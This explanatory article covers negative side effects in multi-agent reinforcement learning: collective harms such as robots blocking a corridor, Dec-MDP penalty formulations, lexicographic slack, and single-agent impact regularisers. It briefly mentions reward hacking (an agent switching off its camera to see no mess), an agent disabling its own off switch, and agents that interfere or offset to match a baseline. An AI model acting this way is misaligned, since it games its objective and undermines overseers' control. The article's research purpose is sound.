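# Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Penalising Harm That No Single Agent Causes Alone

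## What is a negative side effect, and what changes when several agents act at once?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs and robots that learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. A team of such learners can do damage that none of its members would do alone. In a narrow warehouse corridor, for example, a worker can squeeze past one robot carrying a large shelf, but not past three carrying shelves through at the same time. None of the robots has malfunctioned. Each took the quickest route to the counter, which would have left room for the worker if the other two robots had been elsewhere. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) introduce the problem with a similar corridor example in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*.

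The blocked corridor is a collective side effect, meaning an undesirable by-product of several agents' combined behaviour that is absent or negligible when each agent acts alone. To see why it is awkward to prevent, we need to know how a learning agent chooses its actions.

### How a learning agent chooses

An agent is anything that observes its situation and picks an action. The state is a list of facts describing that situation. For a warehouse robot, the state is where it stands, whether it is carrying a shelf, and how large the shelf is. After every action, the agent receives a reward, a number the designers use to score its performance on the job they gave it, called its primary task. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy using the rewards the agent receives.

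The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

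$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The Q-value of an action is the same total on the supposition that the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

An agent that has learned the Q-values of the best policy needs only to pick the action with the highest one.

Suppose a robot carrying a shelf is at a junction, where it can reach the counter in ten steps through a corridor or in fourteen by going around. The designers want it to be fast, so it loses one point for every step. Without discounting, the Q-values are −10 for the corridor and −14 for the detour, whether or not a worker is waiting at the far end of the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor.

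### What the objective leaves out

A negative side effect is an undesirable change to the world that the agent's stated objective neither requires nor forbids. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

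An MDP's reward function gives zero value to whatever it omits, including the vase, even though the designer never decided that the vase was worthless. An agent that maximises reward will therefore sacrifice anything omitted for any gain, however slight, such as the four steps saved at the junction. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because a room also contains electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything that could be damaged in advance. They also expect side effects to be bad more often than good, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance tends to move things away from what they want. There are exceptions, and they point out that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The side effects that matter are externalities,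 which are costs that a decision imposes on parties whose interests the decision-maker does not count.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward by a trick, such as switching off its camera so that it sees no mess to clean. The box-moving robot, by contrast, actually moves the box. Side effects can occur even when the designers chose a good goal. In their survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Passengers want cars to avoid obstacles, but these cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a gull into leaving.

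Two years later, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) gave a formal definition for the single agent in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model of the room doesn't include rugs. They write $N(\zeta, E)$ for the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions, in the environment $E$. A separate function sets the penalty, which depends on how much the user minds the side effect, since some people will tolerate a dirty rug if the clean route takes ten times as long.

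This definition takes one agent's trajectory as its input, but in the corridor the probability of harm also depends on what the other robots do. The same ten steps have a probability of harm near zero when the corridor is empty and near one when two other shelves are coming through. We can keep the definition by counting the other robots as part of the environment $E$. But those robots are learning too, so $E$ changes whenever one of them changes its route.

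### Three ways for several agents to be involved in harm

When one agent alone harms another, the harm is not collective in the sense meant here. The survey's example is a self-driving car that drives fast through a puddle and soaks nearby pedestrians. The car causes all the harm and could prevent it by slowing down. *Be Considerate* (2021) addresses this situation by proposing that a learning agent consider the future welfare of others in the environment, and their continued ability to act, as well as its own task.

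In other cases many small harms add up. In June 2026 residents of Westchester, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, complained that Waymo's driverless taxis kept parking on their blocks at all hours. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) describes quiet streets that had become staging areas for the fleet. One parked taxi is unremarkable, but each takes up a space, so the harm grows with the number of taxis.

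Some harm occurs only when several agents act together. Another Waymo case, from San Francisco in August 2024, comes close to a pure example. To prevent low-speed crashes, the company had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle backed too close. In a parking lot full of Waymos, the cars set one another off at random times of the day and night and woke the neighbours, according to KFSN's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024). A single Waymo in that lot would have had no other Waymo to honk at. The company traced the noise to its crash-avoidance software and not to anything the cars had learned as a team, so the episode illustrates the form of the harm but is little evidence of how learners come to cause it.

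Let $D$ be the damage a group does. For the parked taxis, $D$ for two cars is roughly the sum of $D$ for each car alone, so penalising each car for its own small nuisance would account for all the damage. For the shelves, $D$ is zero for each robot alone but positive for the three together, because together they block the corridor. Penalties based on the damage each robot does by itself would therefore all be zero.

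The border between individual and collective side effects is not sharp, because the definition of a collective side effect allows for harm that is "negligible" when an agent acts alone, and what counts as negligible is a matter of judgement. Both kinds can also occur at once on the same street, where every taxi takes one parking space and the taxi that takes the last one leaves the residents with nowhere to park.

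Before anyone had built a method to address the problem, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), an early proposal for building AI systems that change the world very little, warned that a series of such systems might have a large impact together even if no single one did. It also gives a benign example, in which an asteroid is approaching and two AI systems, each designed to have hardly any impact on its own, separately compute one coordinate each for aiming a laser at it. The laser deflects the asteroid if it has both coordinates, but with only one it misses and nothing changes. This example has the same structure as the corridor, except that people want the result.

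### What the research takes for granted

The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues listed side effects among several agents as an open question, since existing work had studied the effects of one agent's actions. They saw an opportunity in teams, because one agent might be able to undo what another had done. But a person's complaint about the result of a joint action does not show which agent caused it, so they also called for a way to identify "the agent" whose actions were responsible. That singular wording does not fit the corridor example, where no single agent is responsible.

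Two methods designed for multi-agent side effects appeared in 2024. Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide a penalty for the whole team into a separate penalty for each robot. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues let neighbouring agents work out their actions together. In that paper's opening example, four robots push boxes in a large space, and the floor makes a loud noise when adjacent robots push at the same time. In its second example, robots paint a building where people are also working, and a narrow corridor becomes congested when more than one robot is in it.

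The two methods share most of their assumptions. The agents are cooperative and competent. Each has a model that contains everything it needs for its own task, and can do that task well without help. No agent's policy causes more than negligible side effects when executed alone. The agents do not know about the harm beforehand, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's design, a central monitor has a model of the side effects and their penalty, either supplied by the designers or learned from human feedback. In the method of Choudhury and colleagues, a simulator learns from people who approve or disapprove of joint actions.

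The harm is also assumed to be undesirable but not catastrophic, and not to stop the agents from finishing their work. This assumption matters because both methods put the primary task first and reduce side effects only as far as the task permits. That order of priorities is defensible when a worker has to wait at a corridor, but not when a worker might be crushed. According to the 2020 survey, an earlier single-agent method with the same ordering is unsuitable for safety-critical consequences.

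Choudhury and colleagues add two conditions. The groups that cause harm together must be much smaller than the whole team, and the harm must follow immediately from what the agents do in a given state. The second condition excludes slow damage, such as a floor that wears through after months of traffic.

They also observe that a side effect can be unavoidable for one agent but avoidable for several, if they coordinate. The survey had sorted side effects into avoidable and unavoidable ones according to whether the agent can do its task without them. If the corridor is the only way to the counter, a robot cannot choose another route, but three robots can still go through one at a time.

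### Where the difficulty lies

Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that a robot's movements and its task reward depend only on its own state and action. The robots get in the worker's way but not in one another's. If only the tasks count, a team of three is therefore three separate MDPs. With 100 states and 5 actions per robot, each needs 500 Q-values, for a total of 1,500. A penalty for blocking the corridor depends on where all three robots are, so it doesn't fit in any one of the three MDPs. The robots now have to take one another into account because of a worker who plays no part in their tasks. A single table over every combination of states and actions would need $100^3 \times 5^3$ entries, which is 125 million.

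Blame is also ambiguous. Suppose the worker can just get past two shelves but not three. If three robots are in the corridor, any one of them could have kept it open by going round, so each appears fully responsible. If there are five, the corridor is even more blocked, yet each robot appears innocent because no single one could have kept it open.

Even if we agreed on which agent caused a harm, we would still have to decide which agent should give way. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a team of agents shares a limit and their training already includes the quantity to be limited. In its example, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Either robot can avoid a collision equally well, but a delay is worse for the loaded robot. A shared penalty for collisions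 prevents the crash but doesn't determine which robot should wait. In this example, splitting the penalty equally leaves both robots standing still.

Finally, tests on one agent at a time will not find the harm. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and the responses fell behind, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. One car at one dark signal would very probably have passed any test,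 because the overload appeared when many cars sent requests at once.

Researchers working with teams of language models and other generative systems have met the same obstacle. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies collective failures that nobody can predict from any single agent in isolation, such as a majority swaying the group towards a biased decision. It attributes the shortage of systematic evidence largely to a lack of controlled settings for isolating these failures.

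Testing agents in groups is the obvious remedy, but the number of tests grows quickly with group size. A warehouse with 25 robots needs 25 tests to cover each robot alone, 300 to cover every pair, and 2,300 to cover every trio. Even a test of the right trio can miss the problem, because three robots carrying large shelves block the corridor only if they arrive together.

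## How is a collective side effect written as a penalty?

The robots learn from numbers, so to discourage them from blocking a corridor with three large shelves, the designers have to express the blockage as a joint penalty, one number applied to the whole team. The designers also have to decide how much task performance the team may give up to reduce that penalty. Both steps need a model that covers all the agents at once.

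### A model for a team

The standard model is the decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* as an MDP with several controllers. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. The next state and the reward depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions. The agents' combined observations determine the state exactly, although usually no agent knows it alone. A solution is a joint policy, one policy per agent, with the highest expected total reward for the team.

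In this general form, anything one agent does can affect any other. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, set out the conditions under which the problem comes apart. The state must divide into a part $s_i$ for each agent, plus external features such as the weather, which no agent can influence. Leaving the external features aside, transition independence means that each part changes only in response to its own agent:

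$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Reward independence, in its most common form, means that the team's reward is the sum of individual rewards:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i} R_i(s_i, a_i)$$

Each agent must also see its own part of the state fully and observe nothing that depends on the others. When all these conditions hold, the Dec-MDP splits into one ordinary MDP per agent.

The split works because robot 1 has no influence on where robot 2 goes. The probability that robot 2 reaches any given state therefore depends on robot 2's policy alone, and so does its expected reward. The value of a joint policy is then a sum in which every term contains a single policy:

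$$V(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) = \sum_{i} V_i(\pi_i)$$

Such a sum is largest when each term is largest, so every robot can improve its own policy without knowing that the others exist.

Transition independence is a strong assumption. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives an example in which it fails because two rovers push the same obstacle from opposite sides, so where each one ends up depends on what the other does. Becker and colleagues defend the assumption for surveillance drones, arguing that one square of their map stands for a mile of airspace, which has room for many aircraft. The assumption is harder to defend in a narrow corridor, where three robots whose shelves leave no room for a worker would probably also slow one another down.

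### What a joint penalty breaks

Suppose two robots independently use the corridor at a given moment with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the team receives a penalty of 10 if both are there. The expected penalty is $10\,p_1 p_2$. This is a product of the two probabilities, so it cannot be written as one term for robot 1 plus another for robot 2.

Suppose a robot loses 4 points by going around. If robot 2 always takes the corridor, robot 1 should go around, because entering would save 4 points but lose the team 10. If robot 2 always goes around, robot 1 should take the corridor. Robot 1's own state and action are the same in both cases, so no fixed penalty for entering the corridor gives the right answer in both. Becker and colleagues use the fact that once robot 2's policy is fixed, robot 1 faces an ordinary MDP with an extra penalty of $10\,p_2$ for entering, where $p_2$ is the probability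 that robot 2 takes the corridor. But the designers are trying to choose both policies at once.

A central planner could choose the joint action for all the robots. With five actions each, two robots have $5^2 = 25$ joint actions, which is manageable. Ten robots have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$, and the planner has to compare them in every joint state.

Complexity theory measures this difficulty more generally. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete. NEXP allows exponentially long solutions and exponential time to check them, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method. The results below are for tasks with a finite number of steps.

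| Problem | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
| Several agents, fully independent | One P-complete problem per agent |
| Independent movements and observations, joint reward or penalty | NP-complete |
| Independent rewards, but dependent movements and observations | NEXP-complete |
| General Dec-MDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the general Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete. Becker and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when the agents interact only through a joint reward. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, proved that independent rewards alone do not make the general problem any easier. A joint penalty therefore adds less complexity than agents affecting one another's movements. If the robots also obstruct one another, the problem is no longer guaranteed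 to be in NP.

A Dec-MDP is very hard to solve even though the agents' observations jointly reveal the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in a shorter paper with the same title, give a simple argument for three agents. Two agents act on incomplete information, while a third sees the entire state but has only one possible action and cannot communicate with the others. The three observations together determine the state, so the problem counts as a Dec-MDP, but the first two agents know no more than they would without the third.

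Communication would help the agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if a channel makes all observations public, the decentralised problem becomes a centralised one again. The agents then know one another's situation, but the central planner still has 9.8 million joint actions to consider.

### The two published forms

Rustagi and Saisubramanian call their model a multi-agent side effects MDP, or MASE-MDP. It is a Dec-MDP with two reward functions. $R_1$ covers the tasks and is independent across agents, while $R_N$ covers the side effects and is joint. Completing the tasks takes priority over avoiding the side effects.

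Rustagi and Saisubramanian sort the facts that make up a state into three kinds. Local features, such as a robot's position, belong to one agent. Static global features, such as ocean currents, affect every agent but none can change them. Dynamic global features are properties of the environment that agents can change, such as the sizes and locations of the shelves they move. The penalty depends only on the dynamic global features $f_{gd}$ of the joint state:

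$$R_N(s) = \Omega(f_{gd})$$

$\Omega$ can be any function. It can be zero for two large shelves in a corridor and 10 for three, or it can rise with every extra shelf. Restricting its input makes it easier to work out later what each robot could have changed, which is how the method divides the penalty. But the restriction also keeps actions out of the formula. If the harm is a noise that occurs when two robots push boxes at the same time, the state must record whether each robot is pushing.

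Dynamic global features are also hard to reconcile with transition independence. Becker and colleagues define this independence so that a feature agents can change belongs to exactly one of them. If any robot could move any shelf, a shelf's position would depend on several robots, as with the rovers' obstacle. The warehouse in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's tests avoids this conflict because each robot has its own assigned shelf and the robot's state includes that shelf's size. The supposedly shared features are therefore a collection of private ones. A rubbish bin that every robot can fill would be harder to fit into the model.

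Choudhury and colleagues build the penalty from smaller pieces. Their interaction graph records which subgroups of agents can cause a side effect together. Each subgroup $l$ has a penalty function of its own, which depends on the states and actions of its members, and the joint penalty is the sum:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l, a_l)$$

If ten robots with five actions each push boxes in a row, and only neighbours make noise together, the penalty is a sum over nine neighbouring pairs. Each pair has 25 joint actions, so 225 numbers describe the penalty in any given state, compared with 9.8 million if every joint action of the ten robots had its own penalty. The same kind of sum is standard in distributed constraint optimisation, where agents jointly choose values for their variables to minimise a total cost. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli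 and Yeoh, 2016) surveys this field, in which a cost function can cover any number of variables.

In principle, the subgroup form can express any penalty on the current state and action, because one of the subgroups could be the whole team, but then it saves nothing. It is useful when harm is local, as with robots that keep to their own areas. The designers must also know in advance which agents can cause harm together, since Choudhury and colleagues assume that the graph is given. In a warehouse where any three of 25 robots might meet in a corridor, the graph would need all 2,300 trios. Choudhury and colleagues leave side effects among changing subsets of agents to future work.

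### Harm that comes later

Choudhury and colleagues assume that harm is immediate. This rules out a floor panel that gives way after the fiftieth heavy load, because the fiftieth crossing looks the same as the first.

One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If each robot keeps a count of its own crossings, the total wear is a function of the joint state and a MASE-MDP can penalise it. Separate counts also preserve transition independence, since no robot's count depends on another's. However, they enlarge the state space. Adding a count from 0 to 10 to a robot with 100 states gives it 1,100 states.

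Becker and colleagues had already developed a more compact form for a different purpose, planning planetary rover missions. They attach a reward or penalty $c_k$ to a group of at least two agents. The team receives it if each agent in the group experiences a specified event at any point in its history, even if the events are hours apart. If the agents move independently, the expected penalty is $c_k$ times the product of the probabilities of the agents' events. This could describe two robots that each drive a heavy load over the same weak panel, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. The form can also express conditions on the order and timing of events, but Becker and colleagues say this is not very practical, because each such condition becomes as many separate conditions as there are time steps.

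The people who give feedback in Choudhury and colleagues' method have no reason to disapprove of a joint action whose harm is still months away, so writing a formula is not the main obstacle to penalising delayed harm.

### A test for "no single agent"

The condition that agents do no harm when they act alone is easy to write as a formula. Let $v(C)$ be the penalty when the agents in a set $C$ carry out their policies and all the others stay away, and let $N$ be the whole team. The side effect is collective if

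$$v(\{i\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i, \quad \text{and} \quad v(N) > 0$$

Replacing the zero with a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for negligible harm. Someone still has to define "stay away", because a robot parked in the corridor takes up room even when it does nothing.

The three shelves pass this test. Three parked taxis that each take up one space fail it, because each taxi alone already has a penalty of 1. Suppose the street has only three spaces, and losing all of them adds a penalty of 5 for the harm to residents. The total penalty is then 8. More than half of it arises only when all three taxis are there, but the harm still fails the strict test, so a yes-or-no test is too crude for such cases.

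### Splitting a penalty into contributions

Cooperative game theory has a tool for this, which neither 2024 paper uses. The Harsanyi dividend of a set of agents, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the penalty that appears only when that exact set is complete. It equals the set's penalty minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

$$\Delta(C) = v(C) - \sum_{D \subsetneq C} \Delta(D)$$

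The dividends of all the sets of agents in the team add up to $v(N)$. For the taxis, each single taxi has a dividend of 1, each pair has 0, and the trio has 5, so the individual part of the harm is 3 and the collective part is 5. A side effect is purely collective when each individual agent's dividend is zero.

The table applies the rule to two versions of the corridor with three robots. Any two shelves block the corridor in one version, while it takes all three to block it in the other. The penalty for a blocked corridor is 10 in both.

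| Robots in the corridor | Penalty if two block it | Dividend | Penalty if only three block it | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two (each of three pairs) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | −20 | 10 | 10 |

When two shelves are enough, the three pairs contribute 30 in total, but the actual penalty is 10, so the trio contributes −20. The −20 corrects for counting the same harm three times, once for each pair, and does not mean that the third robot does any good.

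An interaction graph that contains only pairs can overstate a collective side effect or miss it. If each pair adds a penalty of 10, three robots receive a total of 30 for a blockage that should be penalised by 10, and ten robots, which form 45 pairs, receive 450. The painting example of Choudhury and colleagues has this kind of flat penalty, 10 when more than one robot enters a corridor with a person nearby. If it takes three robots to block the corridor, a graph of pairs misses the side effect because every pair is harmless.

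The designers also cannot assume that larger groups matter less. If any two of four robots can block a corridor, the group of four has a dividend of +30, because the six pairs contribute 60, the four trios contribute −80, and the total must be 10. The dividends keep growing in size and alternating in sign as robots are added. A complete list for $n$ agents has $2^n - 1$ entries, which is 1,023 for ten agents and more than 33 million for 25. When a blockage depends only on how many robots are present, writing the penalty as a function of that number is much simpler.

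### Penalties that level off

When ten robots already block a corridor, an eleventh makes hardly any difference to the worker, so a designer may choose a penalty that rises steeply with the first few agents and then flattens. Such a curve is concave, meaning that each extra agent adds no more to the penalty than the one before it. A concave penalty that is zero for zero agents cannot describe a harm that appears only with several agents, because if the first agent adds nothing, later ones cannot add anything either.

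To prove it, let $f(k)$ be the penalty for $k$ agents, with $f(0)=0$. The first agent adds $f(1)$. By concavity, no later agent adds more than that, so

$$f(n) \le n\,f(1), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad f(1) \ge \frac{f(n)}{n}$$

If $f(1)=0$, then $f(n)$ cannot be positive for any number of agents $n$. If five robots together have a penalty of 10, one robot alone must have a penalty of at least 2.

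Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments use a logarithmic penalty, proportional to $\log(\alpha k + 1)$ for $k$ robots with the same relevant feature, where $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the penalty is to their number. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is proportional to $\log 2$ for one robot and $\log 4$ for three, so a lone robot receives half the penalty for three, although the paper assumes that agents acting alone do no more than negligible harm. The mismatch can be smaller in large teams, because the proof guarantees only that a lone robot receives at least 1/25 of the penalty for 25 robots.

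An easy fix is to replace $k$ with $k-1$ and set the penalty to zero when no robot is present. A single robot then receives no penalty, and the curve still levels off for large groups. If the worker can squeeze past two shelves, using $k-2$ instead starts the penalty at the third robot. The repaired curve is no longer concave over its whole range, since it stays flat before it rises.

### Trading harm against the task

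After defining the penalty, the designers must specify how much task reward the team should give up to avoid it. Let $V_1$ be the expected task reward of a joint policy and $C_N$ its expected total penalty.

The simplest way to write the penalty is as part of a weighted sum. The team maximises $V_1 - \lambda C_N$, where the weight $\lambda$ is the number of task points deducted per unit of harm. If a detour loses four task points but prevents a blockage that counts as 10 units of harm, the team takes the detour whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Ordinary learning algorithms can maximise this sum, but someone has to know what $\lambda$ should be.

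Some reasonable compromises are also not optimal under any penalty weight $\lambda$. Suppose a robot can take a route of 10 steps with a penalty of 10, one of 13 steps with a penalty of 6, or one of 15 steps with no penalty. A manager who can tolerate three extra steps would want the 13-step route. It beats the 10-step route only if $\lambda$ is above 0.75, and the 15-step route only if $\lambda$ is below one third, so no weight makes it the best choice. Tossing a coin between the 10-step and 15-step routes would be better on average, with 12.5 steps and a penalty of 5, but half the deliveries would take 15 steps.

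With a hard limit, designers don't have to decide how much task performance would justify a given harm. The team maximises $V_1$ on condition that $C_N \le d$, where $d$ is the most harm the designers will accept. This is the usual approach in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, including the 2026 work by Cao, Fu and colleagues on agents that share a limit. A hard limit puts avoiding harm before the task, so it is the natural choice when a worker might get hurt. But the limit applies only to the expected total, so if $d=1$, the team may still cause a blockage with a harm of 10 in one run out of ten. And if no joint policy satisfies the limit, the problem has no solution.

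Both 2024 methods instead put the task first, which is called lexicographic ordering. If no loss of task value is allowed, the penalty affects only the choice between actions that are equally good for the task. The robot at the junction would then always take the ten-step corridor over the fourteen-step detour, however many workers were waiting. Designers can loosen the ordering with a slack $\delta$, the loss of task value they allow to reduce side effects. For whole policies, this is a hard limit with the roles of task and penalty exchanged, so the team minimises $C_N$ while keeping $V_1$ within $\delta$ of its best possible value.

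Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, supply the rule that both methods use to apply slack. The agent first learns the Q-values for its task, $Q_1$. In each state it then discards every action that is too much worse than the best one, and it chooses among the rest to reduce the penalty:

$$A_2(s) = \{\, a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta \,\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

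The factor $1-\gamma$ is needed because the agent may give up some value at every step. In the worst case, it loses $\eta$ now, a discounted $\gamma\eta$ at the next step, $\gamma^2\eta$ at the one after, and so on. These losses add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of $\delta = 10$, each action may lose at most $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$.

The guarantee is sound, but the rule can be far too strict. With the same discount factor, the robot at the junction loses about 8.0 points by taking the corridor and 10.2 by going around. The extra loss of 2.2 is well within the permitted total of 10, but the rule still excludes the detour because the robot has to commit to it in a single action, and each action may lose at most 0.5. To keep the detour, the designers would have to set the slack to about 44, although a robot that never reached the counter would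 lose only 20 points altogether. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that users can relax in practice, and Choudhury and colleagues also note that it can be conservative.

The rule can also be too lenient. Waiting for one step when the robot is $d$ steps from the counter reduces its return by $0.95^{d}$ points, because it delays everything that follows by one step. At 14 steps the loss is 0.49, so the rule allows the robot to wait, and allows it again at the next step. If waiting there causes no side effects, the second objective gives the robot no reason ever to move on. Waiting forever loses about 9.8 points in total, which is within the slack of 10. Because slack limits only the loss of discounted value, it does not ensure that the robot ever delivers the shelf.

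With several agents, the method must also specify whose slack it is. Choudhury and colleagues give each agent its own $\delta_i$, so ten robots with a slack of 10 each could lose 100 points in total. They describe assigning slack to a group as non-trivial.

A fixed ordering of objectives may be wrong, since keeping a corridor clear matters more when a worker is waiting than when the building is empty. Wray and colleagues let the ordering depend on the state. In their example, a semi-autonomous car favours speed when the driver is alert, but favours roads suited to automated driving when the driver is tired. They prove that no weighted sum can reproduce some of these policies, because different states would need different weights. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) likewise gives each context its own ordering,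 and possibly its own reward functions. Both of the 2024 methods for teams put the task first in every state.

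## Why do penalties designed for one agent miss collective harm?

A designer can write a penalty for blocking the corridor only after learning that robots might block it. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers looked for penalties that need no such knowledge. They measured an agent's impact, meaning how much it changes the world, and deducted reward for it without specifying which changes are bad. Such penalties could in principle catch collective harm that nobody had predicted, but researchers designed them for a single agent. If each member of a team has its own impact penalty, the team can do serious damage while every penalty is zero.

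### Three measures of impact

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), give the form that most impact penalties share:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the baseline, the state that the designers compare with the actual state $s_t$. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference into a number, and $\lambda$ sets how much that number matters relative to the task.

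Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured deviation by what the agent can still bring about. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can, and a discounted version also falls with the number of steps. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

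$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and a vase is intact in 50 of them. An agent that breaks the vase can never reach those 50 again, so without discounting its penalty is 0.5. If it moves a chair that it can move back, the penalty is zero. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, which gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

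Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers supply some auxiliary reward functions for jobs the agent is not meant to do. The agent learns a Q-value $Q_i$ for each one and loses reward when an action changes how well it could do those jobs, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

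$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator scales the penalty so that an action that ruins every auxiliary job receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch gains ability. The auxiliary functions can be random, and five were enough in the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used for testing, apparently because an action that ruins one job tends to ruin many others.

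Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replaced the penalty with a bonus. The agent earns extra reward for leaving the world in a condition where it could carry out an unknown next task:

$$B(s_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_{k} p_k\, V_k(s_t)$$

$B$ is the bonus, $p_k$ is the probability that task $k$ comes next, $V_k$ is the value of the best policy for that task, and $\beta$ is the weight on future tasks. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. In a deterministic environment, the version with a baseline state $b_t$ replaces $V_k(s_t)$ with the smaller of $V_k(s_t)$ and $V_k(b_t)$, so the agent gains nothing by saving a future task that would have become impossible anyway.

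### How other agents enter the baseline

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five of their test environments, while relative reachability did so in three. But they expected relative reachability to do so in all five if it used the same baseline and also counted gains in ability.

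The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the sushi is not in its way. But many states become unreachable once the customer eats the sushi. So with this baseline, penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, which researchers call interference.

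An inaction baseline removes the problem by judging the agent against the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent is no longer penalised for it. In the 2020 tests, an agent with the future-task bonus interfered with the sushi once per episode when it had no baseline, and never when it had an inaction baseline.

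The inaction baseline can also cause offsetting. For example, an agent may be rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, where it would break if the agent did nothing. After collecting its reward, the agent may put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. Turner and colleagues therefore used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. They intended it to account for how other agents, such as humans, respond. The 2020 paper illustrates a weakness of this baseline with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for opening the door whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it.

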